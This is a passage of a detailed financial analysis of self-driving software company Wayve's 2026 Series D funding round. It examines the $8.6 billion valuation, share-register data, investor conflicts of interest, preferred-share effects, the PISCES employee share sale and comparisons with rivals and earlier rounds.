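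The chipmaker gets a hidden discount on the shares only if the start-up would not have bought the processors anyway. Otherwise, the chipmaker could have made the same $40 million profit without investing. Wayve had worked with Nvidia for six years before Nvidia became a shareholder, so much of its spending on Nvidia hardware probably did not depend on the investment. A larger round may still have allowed Wayve to buy more hardware.

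Nissan committed to Wayve's software before it bought shares, so the investment is unlikely to have led to the order, unless the companies were already discussing a stake. The sequence at Mercedes-Benz is harder to interpret. It may have invested in a supplier it had already more or less chosen, or it may have favoured a company it partly owned. The second explanation is less convincing, because a faulty driving system could cost a carmaker far more in recalls and lost sales than it could gain on a minority stake.

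Uber has the most complicated interests because it is a shareholder, will own the robotaxis and is the source of the conditional $300 million. A robotaxi launch with Uber is therefore weaker evidence of demand than an order from a ride-hailing company with no stake in Wayve would be. Passengers have no such conflict, so whether they keep paying for rides is a better measure of demand.

According to Wayve's announcement, financial investors led the round. Lead investors negotiate the price, and Eclipse and Balderton don't sell chips or cloud computing to Wayve, so there is good reason to doubt that Nvidia or Uber simply set the valuation themselves.

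But the lead investors or their affiliates already owned Wayve shares, so they had less reason to avoid overpaying than a new investor would. Suppose a fund holds 5 million shares in a company and plans to buy 1 million more. If the price is $20 instead of $15, the fund pays $5 million more for the new shares but can report an extra $25 million of value on the old ones. The fund still has a reason not to overpay, because the $5 million is cash and the $25 million is only a paper gain.

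Ontario Teachers' may be a better check on the price. Its place among the new investments suggests it had no earlier stake. If so, it had no existing holding to mark up and no product to sell to Wayve. It did not negotiate the price as a lead investor, but it could have declined to invest.

How much it matters that financial investors led the round also depends on the split between financial and strategic money, which nobody has published. If Nvidia invested $500 million and the other five strategic investors $200 million between them, companies that do business with Wayve supplied 58 per cent of the Series D. If all six invested $200 million in total, financial investors supplied five-sixths of it. Commercial motives could have done much more to support the price in the first case.

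Customers also have an ordinary business reason to buy shares. A carmaker that builds driving software into a model needs the supplier to survive for years afterwards to fix faults and provide updates. Investing helps keep the supplier in business and gives both sides a reason to finish a long engineering project. The Mercedes-Benz agreement fits this account, since a production contract followed the investment.

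Even so, the contract is limited evidence of demand. Lambert pointed out that the Mercedes-Benz announcement specified no models, no level of automation and no date firmer than "within the next two years". Orders from carmakers that own no Wayve shares, or licence fees from cars sold to the public, would be stronger evidence.

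## The $8.6 billion valuation

Subtracting the $1.2 billion Series D from Wayve's $8.6 billion post-money valuation gives the pre-money valuation:

$8.6 billion − $1.2 billion = $7.4 billion

The new money bought about 14 per cent of Wayve ($1.2 billion ÷ $8.6 billion). If some of it was used to buy existing shareholders' shares, the investors' stake would be the same, but Wayve would have received less cash.

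### What the company register shows

British companies must report new shares to Companies House, the government's company register. CompTrack's *WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, a page that republishes this data, lists 1,958,315 Wayve shares issued at £392.549 each on 9 February 2026, more than two weeks before Wayve announced the round. Wayve issued another 4,042 at the same price in March. Together, the shares raised £770 million, or about $1.04 billion at $1.35 to the pound.

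That leaves roughly $160 million of the Series D unexplained. CompTrack also lists 257,115 shares issued on 9 February for a total of £25.71. At the full price they would have been worth about $136 million, which would account for most of the unexplained amount if investors had already paid for them in some other way. But they could equally be shares issued to staff who exercised options. Either way, most of the $1.2 billion clearly went into new shares.

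Some of CompTrack's other entries, including its revenue table, look like placeholders, but its share data agrees well with other sources. The site lists 112,830 shares issued in April for £44.3 million, which matches the $60 million extension from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures.

The register also helps with the British Business Bank's £25 million. Global Trade Alert's *United Kingdom* (2026), an entry in a database of government interventions, converts the investment to $33.7 million. There are two ways to work out the bank's stake:

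- Dividing $33.7 million by the $8.6 billion valuation gives 0.39 per cent.
- Dividing £25 million by £392.549 gives about 63,700 shares, which is 0.45 per cent of the 14.03 million shares Wayve had issued by mid-April.

The answers differ because a post-money valuation usually counts shares that haven't been issued yet, mainly those promised to staff as options. At the Series D price, $8.6 billion buys about 16 million shares, so Wayve and its investors probably counted about 2 million options and similar rights on top of the issued shares. The bank owns 0.45 per cent of Wayve now and would own 0.39 per cent if everyone with a right to shares took them up.

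The same difference explains why the data company Beauhurst gives a lower valuation of £5.51 billion (about $7.4 billion), which is almost exactly 14.03 million shares at £392.549 each. Its similarity to the pre-money valuation is a coincidence.

### Whether the valuation includes Uber's conditional money

The $8.6 billion valuation almost certainly excludes the $300 million that Uber will invest if Wayve reaches agreed milestones. Wayve gave the valuation for the $1.2 billion round and mentioned Uber's additional capital separately, as did its lawyers at Latham & Watkins. Blair McDougall, a junior business minister, made the same distinction in a written answer to Parliament in March, describing the rest of the $1.5 billion as "secured in parallel".

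Some press reports combined the two. BusinessCloud wrote in February that "total funding of $1.5bn" brought the valuation to $8.6 billion, and Young later referred to a $1.5 billion round at that price. That would make the pre-money valuation $7.1 billion. But Uber had not met the conditions for buying those shares, so there was no reason to count them.

In April, BusinessCloud reported that the chipmakers' extension had taken the valuation to "almost $9bn", without explaining how. The three chipmakers paid £392.549 a share, the same price as the February investors, so the extension should have raised the valuation by only the $60 million they invested.

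| Basis | Valuation |
|---|---|
| Before the Series D | $7.4 billion |
| After the Series D | $8.6 billion |
| After the April extension, at the same share price | $8.66 billion |
| If Uber also invested its $300 million at that price | $8.96 billion |

The last row fits "almost $9bn" best. BusinessCloud may have added both the extension and Uber's promise to the February figure, although in an earlier article it had treated Uber's money as already included. Or it may have rounded $8.66 billion up. The extension was not a sign that investors thought Wayve had become more valuable since February.

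### Why a post-money valuation can overstate what a company is worth

Valuing every share at the price of the newest ones treats all shares as alike, but venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, the right, if the company is sold, to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

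Suppose an investor pays $200 million for 20 million preferred shares in a company that will then have 100 million shares. The price is $10 a share, so the post-money valuation is $1 billion. Suppose also that only two outcomes are possible, and they are equally likely.

| Outcome | Investor with preferred shares | Holders of the 80 million ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells for $1.5 billion | $300 million (20 per cent) | $1.2 billion |
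| The company sells for $100 million | $100 million (all of it) | Nothing |
| Average | $200 million | $600 million |

The investor paid a fair price, because its shares return $200 million on average. But the whole company is worth $800 million on average, not $1 billion. An ordinary share is worth $7.50, although the headline valuation counts it at $10. The investor was willing to pay $10 partly because its shares are protected against a bad outcome.

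In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), the finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev measured this effect in 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of share from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive across a range of possible outcomes. They then calculated the total company value at which the latest investors paid a fair price. Reported valuations averaged 48 per cent above that value, and for 14 companies they were more than double it.

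Some investors had much stronger protection than in the example above. According to Gornall and Strebulaev, 15 per cent of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a certain return if the company went public, 24 per cent let them veto a flotation at a low price, and 30 per cent promised to repay them before all other investors. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56 per cent. After the adjustments, 65 of the 135 unicorns were worth less than $1 billion.

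The result depends only slightly on the details of the model. The 2017 working paper, for example, put the average overvaluation at 50 per cent. The more important limitation is that the researchers assume the latest investors paid a fair price for their shares. If they were too optimistic about the business, a company could be worth even less than the model suggests.

Wayve has several classes of share. Companies House's *Filing history for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD* lists 14 notices of changes to the name or designation of a share class in August 2025, and the Schiehallion Fund holds Series B preferred shares. Wayve's announcement doesn't describe the rights attached to the Series D shares. The company's articles of association, the rulebook it files with Companies House, would show whether the new investors have a simple liquidation preference or something stronger.

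If Wayve were overvalued by 48 per cent, the average in the study, its fair value would be about $5.8 billion. This figure illustrates the size of the effect and is not an estimate, because the sample was American and is now almost a decade old. The overstatement at any one company also depends on its financing terms and on how likely a bad outcome is.

The practical effects would be greatest if Wayve were sold for a disappointing price. If every investor since 2017 has the right to its money back before other shareholders are paid, investors could claim roughly the first $2.5 billion. A $3 billion sale would still sound like a success, but staff with ordinary shares might receive little from it.

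### The employee share sale in July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Wayve announced that staff could sell $85 million (£63 million) of their shares. Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares or options, which they can't turn into cash until someone can buy them. Wayve wanted to keep employees who might otherwise leave for a company offering more cash. Kendall said the sale reflected a commitment to "retain and reward the best talent in our industry" (Saskia Koopman, 2026, *Wayve hands London private market 'major boost' with $85m share sale*).

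It was Wayve's second such sale. Tech.eu's *Wayve undertakes $85M employee tender offer to “retain talent”* (2026) reported that the first accompanied the Series C in 2024, and that Wayve now had 1,200 employees. Spread evenly, $85 million would be about $71,000 per employee, but the amounts must have varied widely, because only current employees with vested equity (equity they had worked long enough to keep) could take part.

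The 2026 sale took place under the Private Intermittent Securities and Capital Exchange System (PISCES), a set of British rules for trading shares in private companies through occasional auctions. The government introduced it in 2025 as an option between private deals, which are slow and hard to arrange, and a full stock market listing, which brings continuous trading and much heavier disclosure.

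The London Stock Exchange runs one of the venues, the Private Securities Market. According to LSEG's *Wayve completes its first transaction on the Private Securities Market* (2026), a company using it controls how often its shares trade, who may buy them and how the price is set. Wayve's sale was a "permissioned" auction, held on 8 July and open only to approved buyers. Crowdcube, an investment platform, managed the employees' side, and the investment bank Stifel was the sole agent for placing the shares with investors.

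Tax could have made such a sale unattractive to staff. Many British start-ups give employees options under two government schemes, Enterprise Management Incentives and the Company Share Option Plan, which offer favourable tax treatment if the options meet certain conditions. LSEG says the government confirmed in May 2025 that companies could amend existing options for use on PISCES venues without losing that treatment.

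The sale was the largest under PISCES at the time, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Wayve on US$85 Million Employee Secondary Share Sale* (2026). The first PISCES trade came in March from QPlay, a maker of board games, according to Morningstar's *Why Wayve’s Record Pisces Trade Could Mean Fewer IPOs, Not More*.

Wayve could have received only the exercise price paid by employees who had to turn options into shares before selling. For early staff, this price is often a tiny fraction of the share's value.

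The exchange named the agents and advisers but not the buyers, whom Tech.eu described only as new and existing investors. PISCES venues are open only to institutions, wealthy individuals and employees of the companies involved, so the general public could not have bought Wayve shares in the auction.

### How far the employee sale confirms the February price

Koopman and the law firm Edwin Coe both reported that the sale valued Wayve at $8.6 billion. Less reliable coverage, such as Prior's *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* (2026), gives $8.5 billion, about 1 per cent less. If buyers paid exactly the February share price, the shares issued in April should have raised the valuation to about $8.66 billion. The reports probably repeated the Series D valuation without recalculating it.

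The sale is weak evidence that investors were still willing to pay the February price more than four months later, because the company controls so much of the process. Augment's *Wayve's tender and the 81% problem* points out that in a typical employee sale the company chooses the date and the buyers, limits how much each person may sell, and negotiates a price that usually follows the last funding round. Augment has an interest in private-share trading, but LSEG's own description of the market supports Augment's argument.

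The amount, $85 million, was also small, at about 1 per cent of the $8.6 billion valuation. Finding buyers for such a small share of a fashionable company is weak evidence of what the rest would fetch. An existing investor has a reason to pay the old price, since a lower one would cast doubt on the value of the shares it already owns.

Employees usually hold ordinary shares, which should be worth less than the preferred shares sold in a funding round. If the buyers in the July sale paid the full Series D price for ordinary shares, they either thought the preferred shares' extra rights were worth almost nothing or expected Wayve's value to rise. But companies sometimes convert employees' shares into a preferred class as part of a sale, which would have given the buyers those rights too. Published information about the sale doesn't specify which class they received.

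Wayve's shares have no continuous market to compare the valuation with. Forge, an American marketplace for private shares, classes trading interest in Wayve as "limited" and has not calculated a price for the shares, according to Forge's *Wayve stock*.

### How the Schiehallion Fund values its shares

Baillie Gifford's Schiehallion Fund has to estimate the value of its Wayve shares regularly, even when nobody is trading them.

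| Date | Value of Schiehallion's Wayve shares |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $53.3 million |
| 30 November 2025 | $53.8 million |
| 31 January 2026 | $72.8 million |

The first figure comes from Baillie Gifford's *The Schiehallion Fund Valuation 31 October 2025* (2025). The November valuation was less than 1 per cent higher, a change small enough to be a currency movement, because the fund holds the shares in pounds and reports in dollars. Over the next two months the value rose by 35 per cent. By the end of January, Wayve was the fund's fifth-largest holding, behind Bending Spoons, SpaceX, ByteDance and Databricks, according to Scottish Financial Review's *B Gifford’s $1.8bn Schiehallion Fund returns 65%* (2026).

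The Series D negotiations must have been almost finished at the time of the fund's January valuation, because Wayve issued most of the new shares nine days later, on 9 February. Baillie Gifford also invested in the round. The increase therefore probably reflects the Series D price and can't serve as an independent check on it.

The November figure is more useful. Three months before the round, a professional investor that had known Wayve for several years valued its shares at about a quarter less than it did in January. Wayve may have become more valuable as the Nissan contract progressed, or the earlier estimate may have been cautious because there was no recent sale to base it on. Valuers of private companies often leave their estimates almost unchanged between rounds, then adjust them sharply when there is a new price.

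### How Wayve's valuation compares with its rivals'

Rothschild & Co lists Waymo's $16 billion round of February 2026 at a valuation of $110 billion, which excludes the new money. Including it, as Wayve's $8.6 billion does, Waymo's valuation is $126 billion, almost 15 times as much. Waymo already sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities, while Wayve has not yet opened a service without a supervisor on board.

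Nuro is a closer comparison because it also licenses driving software and has a robotaxi partnership with Uber. Forge lists Nuro's last post-money valuation as $6 billion, at $12.79 a share. Wayve's $8.6 billion valuation is 43 per cent higher.

Nuro also shows how far a private company's share price can move from the price in its last round. In September 2026, Forge estimated Nuro's share price at $8.50, about a third below what investors had paid, which would value the whole company at roughly $4 billion. Forge warns that its estimates may rely on very few trades, and the price may be lower partly because the shares on offer are ordinary shares. Even so, $6 billion would be a generous estimate of Nuro's current value.

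| Company | Last post-money valuation | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $126 billion (February 2026) | Runs its own robotaxi service |
| Wayve | $8.6 billion (February 2026) | Licenses driving software to carmakers and for robotaxis |
| Nuro | $6 billion | Licenses driving software |
| May Mobility | $1.29 billion | Runs autonomous shuttles and ride-hailing |
| Helm.ai | $498 million | Supplies driving software to carmakers |
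| Comma.ai | $311 million | Sells driver-assistance kits for existing cars |

The figures for the last four companies come from Forge and date from different times, so the table is only a rough ranking. Helm.ai's low valuation shows that supplying AI driving software to carmakers doesn't by itself make a company worth billions. Investors are paying for Wayve's contracts and for the possibility that the same software will eventually drive without supervision.

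Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to many of the world's carmakers, would be a more demanding comparison. It has annual sales of well over $1 billion, and its shares trade on Nasdaq, where investors can sell if they think the price is too high. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, is also listed there. Both companies' market values change daily, while Wayve's official valuation has not changed since February.

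Young called Wayve's valuation the highest yet for an AI start-up in Britain. UKTN (2026) ranked it second, behind ElevenLabs, a maker of speech-generation software valued at $11 billion.

### The case for and against the price

A rough calculation shows what Wayve would have to achieve. Suppose the Series D investors want a return of 25 per cent a year, a reasonable target for such a risky investment. After five years the company would have to be worth about three times as much:

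$8.6 billion × 1.25⁵ ≈ $26 billion

If the stock market then valued Wayve at ten times its annual revenue, Wayve would need revenue of $2.6 billion a year. At $2,000 per car, the figure SoftBank Vision Fund uses in its example, it would have to license its software for 1.3 million new cars a year. Nissan sells roughly 3 million cars a year and Mercedes-Benz about 2 million, so the software would have to be in about a quarter of the cars the two companies sell. Wayve would need more cars if it issues more shares in the meantime, and fewer if robotaxis bring in substantial fees.

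That is ambitious but conceivable. Carmakers that can't develop such software themselves have few suppliers to choose from, and each additional licence costs Wayve little once engineers have adapted the AI Driver to a car model. Wayve also has more commercial support than it did in February. Lambert noted that the Mercedes-Benz agreement, signed seven months after the investors set the price, will put the AI Driver in premium cars for the first time. Wayve and Uber have opened their London service.

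Neither development settles whether the valuation is justified. Mercedes-Benz has not said how many cars will have the software, and one of Wayve's own investors assumed the price of $2,000 per car. Carmakers are used to pushing down suppliers' prices, and at $500 per car Wayve would need more than 5 million licences a year to reach the same revenue. Wayve describes the London rides as supervised. A robotaxi with a paid employee on board costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so the service is not yet evidence that the business works.

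The lead investors already owned Wayve shares, which gave them less reason to bargain hard over the price. SoftBank's stake was very large. CompTrack lists a SoftBank company, SVF II Pacific, as owning 4,046,891 shares, or 35 per cent, a percentage that matches Wayve's share count before the Series D. At £392.549 a share, that earlier stake is worth about £1.6 billion, and every extra £10 on the share price added about £40 million to its paper value.

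Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which appears to have had no earlier stake, also accepted the price. But new investors in a popular round often can't negotiate the price, and those who thought Wayve was worth only $5 billion would have stayed out, so the valuation reflects only the views of those who invested.

On balance, $8.6 billion is a defensible price for a chance at a very large business, but it is a poor measure of what Wayve could be sold for today. The valuation makes sense only if Wayve gets its software into large numbers of cars, and the first of those cars are not due until 2027.

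### Whether Wayve will go public

A stock market listing would let many more investors judge the price. Kendall's published comments on the July sale were about keeping staff and did not include a date or place for a listing.

The government promoted PISCES as a "stepping stone" to a public listing, but it could instead lead companies to put off listing. Pressure to go public often comes from employees and early investors who want to sell their shares. Ben McMeekin of the venture firm Sapphire Capital Partners, which has invested in QPlay, told Morningstar that some companies may delay listing because "they no longer need to go public to create liquidity". Dan Hirschovits, a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings, thought PISCES could serve as either a step towards listing or an alternative to it, since some companies are not ready to list and others have no plan to.

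The July sale relieved only some of that pressure on Wayve. It was open to current employees but not to the venture funds that have backed the company since 2019. Such funds normally have to return money to their own investors after about ten years, and an $85 million auction is far too small for a shareholder with a stake worth more than £1 billion.

Wayve would be a prized listing for London's stock market. Edwin Coe's *Wayve, PISCES and the question AIM should be asking* argues that it is the kind of company that should anchor a London flotation, and contrasts the employee sale with the flotations that Boots, Visma and Loveholidays had shelved or delayed. Wayve could also list in New York, where Mobileye and Aurora are listed and investors are more used to valuing self-driving companies.

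Preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones when a company goes public, so investors lose their right to be repaid first and every share is worth the same. While Wayve remains private, the $8.6 billion valuation depends on treating employees' shares as equal in value to those the Series D investors bought.

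## How the round compares with Wayve's earlier fundraising

The $1.2 billion Series D raised only 14 per cent more cash than the $1.05 billion Series C of May 2024, whereas each earlier lettered round had been at least five times the size of the one before. The price and the investors changed more in 2026. Wayve sold a much smaller share of the company for similar money, and carmakers invested in it for the first time.

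| Round | Date | Amount | Size relative to previous round | Lead | Other main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | September 2017 | £2.5 million (about $3.3 million) | – | Compound | Fly Ventures, Firstminute Capital | Undisclosed |
| Series A | November 2019 | $20 million | 6 times | Eclipse | Balderton, the seed investors | Undisclosed |
| Series B | January 2022 | $200 million | 10 times | Eclipse | D1 Capital Partners, Baillie Gifford, Microsoft, Virgin | Undisclosed |
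| Series C | May 2024 | $1.05 billion | 5.25 times | SoftBank | Nvidia, Microsoft | Undisclosed |
| Series C extension | August 2024 | Undisclosed | – | – | Uber | Undisclosed |
| Series D | February 2026 | $1.2 billion | 1.14 times | Eclipse, Balderton, SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Uber, three carmakers, Ontario Teachers' | $8.6 billion |

The 14 per cent figure excludes the extensions to both rounds. With the chipmakers' $60 million, the Series D was 20 per cent larger than the original Series C. Adding Uber's 2024 investment to the Series C would narrow the gap. If Uber invested $100 million, for example, the extended Series D would be about 10 per cent larger than the extended Series C.

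### Seed money and the Series A

The seed round is the least certain entry because Wayve doesn't appear to have published the amount. The £2.5 million figure comes from Nordic 9's deal database. *Wayve in a £2.5M round led by Compound VC* (2017) dates the round to 1 September 2017, within weeks of the company's founding. It converts the amount to $3.83 million, but at that month's exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound, it was closer to $3.3 million.

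The investors' names are better documented. CREtech's *This UK startup thinks it can win the self-driving car race*, an article on Wayve's public launch, lists Fly Ventures, Firstminute Capital and the New York venture firm Compound. Nordic 9 adds Zoubin Ghahramani, in whose Cambridge group Shah did his doctorate.

Winterroth (2019) announced first-hand on 18 November, in *Machine Learning Will Fuel the Next Wave of Self-Driving Cars*, that Eclipse had led Wayve's $20 million Series A. The University of Cambridge reported the same amount. Wayve had about 20 staff at the time. That spring, its car had driven on roads it had never driven on before, using only cameras, a simple sat-nav map and its neural network. The new money paid for a pilot fleet of Jaguar I-PACE electric cars in central London.

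Winterroth argued that more money, data or test cars would not make the established modular designs work, and that the operating costs of a system that learned to drive need not grow in proportion to its fleet. As evidence that such a system could work on real streets, Winterroth cited Wayve's own video of the spring drive. Eclipse was investing on the strength of a research result, and $20 million was a modest sum for finding out whether it held up.

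### The Series B and delivery vans

Eclipse also led the $200 million Series B in January 2022, as its law firm, Latham & Watkins, confirms in *Latham Advises Eclipse Ventures on Wayve's US$1.05 Billion Series C* (2024). According to Balderton's *Wayve raises $200M to accelerate the development of AV2.0*, the new investors were D1 Capital Partners, Baillie Gifford, Moore Strategic Ventures and Linse Capital, with further support from Microsoft and Virgin.

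Winterroth wrote in Eclipse's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Autonomous Vehicles* that Wayve had 125 staff by then. The grocers Ocado and Asda and the parcel company DPD also gave it a cheap source of driving data by letting it collect recordings from their delivery fleets.

When it raised $200M, Wayve planned to build L4 prototypes of cars and delivery vans, run delivery pilots with its partners and become the first company to deploy self-driving vehicles in 100 cities, according to Robotics 24/7's *Wayve Obtains $200M to Develop 'AV2.0,' the Next Wave of Autonomous Vehicles*. Four years later, it was raising money for supervised software in consumer cars and for robotaxis. Neither Ocado nor Virgin is among the named investors in the Series D, though both may still own shares.

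Wayve said at the time that it had raised more than $258 million since its founding. The seed round, Series A and Series B add up to about $223 million. Village, a company database, lists two smaller investments that would account for most of the difference: $20 million from Eclipse and others in August 2020, and $14 million from Ocado in October 2021. Village is a weak source, since the total it gives for Wayve is lower than the sum of its own entries. But adding these two amounts to the three rounds gives about $257 million, close to Wayve's figure, so they are probably about right.

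Wayve gave no valuation for the Series B. SME Today (2022) reported that Gerard Grech, the founding chief executive of the start-up network Tech Nation, said Wayve was "likely" Britain's first technology unicorn of the year. Robotics 24/7 described Wayve's unicorn status as speculation. A valuation of $1 billion would mean Wayve sold a 20 per cent stake for the $200 million, which is normal for such a round. That makes Grech's guess reasonable, but it isn't evidence of the actual valuation.

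### The Series C and Uber's addition

Wayve announced the Series C on 7 May 2024. According to Wayve, SoftBank led it and took a board seat, Nvidia invested for the first time, and Microsoft invested again. The round was the largest for an AI start-up in Europe at the time, about twice the $500 million that Germany's Aleph Alpha had announced six months earlier.

The company had grown to 250 employees in London, Silicon Valley and Vancouver, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Alumnus Dr Alex Kendall accelerates the development of self-driving cars*. Clarke reported in *Nvidia, Softbank, Microsoft back UK AI driving startup Wayve with US$1 billion* that the company had fitted its software to several vehicles, including the Jaguar I-Pace and Ford Mustang. Its researchers had also built LINGO, a model that can explain a car's driving decisions in words, and GAIA, which generates artificial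 driving scenes.

Wayve had yet to earn any revenue when it raised $1bn in 2024, according to Sifted's *Wayve raises $1bn from NVIDIA and Microsoft in Europe's largest AI round* (2024). Cole (2024) reported in *Nvidia backs UK self-driving startup Wayve* that talks with carmakers were continuing. SoftBank and the other investors were therefore funding technology that no carmaker had publicly agreed to put into production.

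Reports from that month disagree about how much Wayve had raised in total. Sifted gave $1.26 billion, citing the data company Dealroom. Prakash (2024), in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion*, put the earlier rounds at $300 million, which would make the total $1.35 billion. The best figure adds the Series C to the $258 million Wayve itself had reported in 2022:

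$258 million + $1,050 million = $1,308 million

Three months later, Uber agreed to invest in an extension of the Series C. Wayve did not publish the amount. The two companies said that future cars with Wayve's software would join Uber's network in "multiple markets", without naming a city or a date.

Reuters' later total of $2.8 billion weakly suggests that Uber invested no more than about $40 million in 2024. The $1,308 million and the $1.5 billion secured in 2026 add up to $2.81 billion, so a larger investment from Uber would have brought the total to $2.9 billion after rounding. But Reuters may have left out Uber's undisclosed sum, and the other amounts are themselves rounded.

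### How much the price rose after the Series C

Wayve did not disclose a valuation for the Series C either. Databases such as Salestools' *Wayve Raises $1.05B in Series C* give a figure of $2.5 billion, but Salestools cites no source for it. If that figure is right, the 2026 pre-money valuation of $7.4 billion was about three times Wayve's value 21 months earlier. The $8.6 billion valuation is 3.4 times the Series C figure, but it includes the new money.

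The company register offers a way to check the $2.5 billion. It shows a SoftBank company holding 4,046,891 Wayve shares before the Series D. SoftBank was a new investor in 2024, so it presumably bought most or all of them in the Series C. Even if it had supplied every dollar of that round, it would have paid no more than:

$1.05 billion ÷ 4,046,891 shares ≈ $259 per share

Investors in the Series D paid £392.549 a share, or about $530, so the price at least doubled. Valuing the shares that existed before the Series D at $259 instead of $530 gives a ceiling for Wayve's value after the Series C:

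$7.4 billion × ($259 ÷ $530) ≈ $3.6 billion

The true figure should be lower, because Nvidia and Microsoft paid for part of the round. The ceiling could be too low if SoftBank also bought shares outside the round, for example by buying out early investors.

Baillie Gifford's Schiehallion Fund valued its Wayve shares at $33.4 million a week before the Series C announcement (*Valuation as at 30 April 2024*, 2024) and at $34.0 million a month later (*Valuation as at 31 May 2024*, 2024). The increase is about the size of the pound's rise against the dollar that month. At the end of the year, the fund again valued the shares at $33.4 million (*Valuation as at 31 December 2024*, 2024).

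A group separate from the Schiehallion Fund's portfolio managers normally revalues each private holding every three months, and more often after significant news. The valuers must therefore have considered the Series C price by the end of 2024 and left the value of the shares almost unchanged. They had probably allowed for the new price before the announcement, as they seem to have done with the Series D. The holding's value rose from $34.0 million in May 2024 to $72.8 million in January 2026, a factor of 2.1. If the whole company's value rose by the same proportion, it was worth about $3.5 billion after the Series C.

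| Basis | Implied value after the Series C | Rise in share price by the Series D |
|---|---|---|
| Database figure, unsourced | $2.5 billion | 3.0 times |
| Schiehallion's valuations | $3.5 billion | 2.1 times |
| Ceiling from SoftBank's shareholding | $3.6 billion | 2.0 times |

These estimates assume that the number of shares and options didn't change between the rounds. They can be checked by working out what SoftBank would have paid for its shares under each one. At $2.5 billion, the shares would have cost about $725 million, or 69 per cent of the Series C, which is plausible for a lead investor. At $3.5 billion, they would have cost about $1 billion, leaving only about $50 million for Nvidia, Microsoft and everyone else. That seems too little, so the true figure is probably in between, and the database figure may be close, though nobody has shown where it came from.

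The exact increase in Wayve's valuation cannot be calculated, but a rise of between two and three times is a reasonable estimate. The Series D diluted existing shareholders much less than the Series C had, since its investors received 14 per cent of the company for $1.2 billion, compared with somewhere between 29 and 42 per cent for $1.05 billion in the earlier round.

### Nissan, Uber and the 500-city tests

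Some of that increase reflects what Wayve achieved between the two rounds. The most important step was probably its 2025 production agreement with Nissan, with a launch planned from fiscal year 2027. In 2024, investors had to guess whether any large manufacturer would build the software into a car.

The Uber partnership also became more specific. The 2024 agreement didn't specify a city or date, but in 2025 the companies chose to hold their first public trials in London in 2026. By the Series D, they were planning for more than 10 markets.

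In 2025 Wayve road-tested a single version of the AI Driver in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, in a programme it called the AI-500 Roadshow. Wayve described the driving as "zero-shot", a machine-learning term for doing a task in a new setting without extra training on data from that setting.

Wayve trains its main model on recordings from more than 70 countries, including some from places on the tour. It had no local data for 219 cities, fewer than 10 kilometres of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. Wayve's wording leaves unclear whether the 260 include the 219. If they do, these categories cover 341 cities, and Wayve had more than 100 kilometres of data for each of the remaining 160 or so. If they don't, the categories cover 560 cities.

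The 219 cities are the strongest part of the result, because a network that had only memorised familiar streets would struggle in a city it had no recordings of, where junction layouts, signs and driving habits are different. Ten kilometres of data is perhaps only half an hour of city driving, so the cities in that group are nearly as good a test.

This matters more to a carmaker than to a robotaxi operator. An operator can choose one city and spend a year preparing for it, but a carmaker sells the same model across whole continents and can't control where its customers drive. The tests suggest Wayve's software can at least function across that range of places.

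They reveal much less about how well it drove. Besides the number of human interventions, Wayve's account of the tour omits the distance covered in each city, the weather and the traffic. A car could complete a short route in 500 cities and still make a dangerous mistake every few hundred kilometres. That error rate would be tolerable in a supervised system but not in a driverless one. The tour also didn't meet Wayve's 2022 goal of being the first to deploy in 100 cities, because testing a car in a city is far easier than running a service there.

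### The wider recovery in self-driving investment

Wayve also benefited from better timing. In May 2024 Prakash could list a recall and heavy job cuts at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and Apple's decision to abandon its car project. By February 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities and had just raised $16 billion. Waymo's expansion made it easier to believe that self-driving cars could become a large business, including for companies that supply only the software.

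The Schiehallion fund held shares in both Wayve and its American competitor Nuro throughout 2025, and the same group valued both companies. Comparing the two valuations helps to separate Wayve's own progress from the general recovery.

| Period | Change in value of Wayve shares | Change in value of Nuro shares |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to November 2025 | +61% | +54% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | +35% | None |

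The Nuro figure for the first period excludes a small purchase of new shares. The pound gained about 6 per cent against the dollar over those 11 months. Without that gain, Wayve's rise would have been about 52 per cent, almost the same as Nuro's. Baillie Gifford's valuers therefore treated the two companies much alike up to November 2025, despite Wayve's contract with Nissan and its 500-city tour.

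This suggests that much of the increase came from investors becoming willing to pay more for driving software in general. It isn't proof, because Nuro had good news of its own in 2025, including a large investment and robotaxi deal with Uber. Only Wayve had the further 35 per cent increase as the Series D approached.

### The funding talks of 2025

The first public sign of the Series D price came on 13 October 2025, when the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Wayve was in talks with Microsoft and SoftBank. Bloomberg's *Wayve in Talks to Raise $2 Billion from Microsoft, SoftBank* (2025) gave the figures as up to $2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion. Highways News' *Wayve 'in talks' with Microsoft and SoftBank to raise $2bn* reported details that many headlines left out, including that the range under discussion was $1 billion to $2 billion and that the talks were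 at an early stage with no valuation set.

The reports came a month after Nvidia's letter of intent about a possible $500 million investment, and while investors were putting billions into AI start-ups, as DealStreetAsia's *Microsoft, SoftBank in talks for $2b investment in UK auto tech firm* noted.

Wayve raised $1.2 billion, near the bottom of the reported range, or $1.5 billion if Uber pays its conditional $300 million. The $2 billion figure was only the top of an early range, so raising less was not a failure. Wayve may have preferred to sell fewer shares. If it had raised $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $8 billion, its existing shareholders would have given up 25 per cent of the company instead of 14 per cent.

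It is unclear from the October summaries whether the $8 billion valuation included the new money. If it did, the final valuation of $8.6 billion was 7.5 per cent higher than expected. If it didn't, the comparable final figure is $7.4 billion, which is 7.5 per cent lower. The summaries are therefore not enough to judge whether Wayve's bargaining position improved over the winter.

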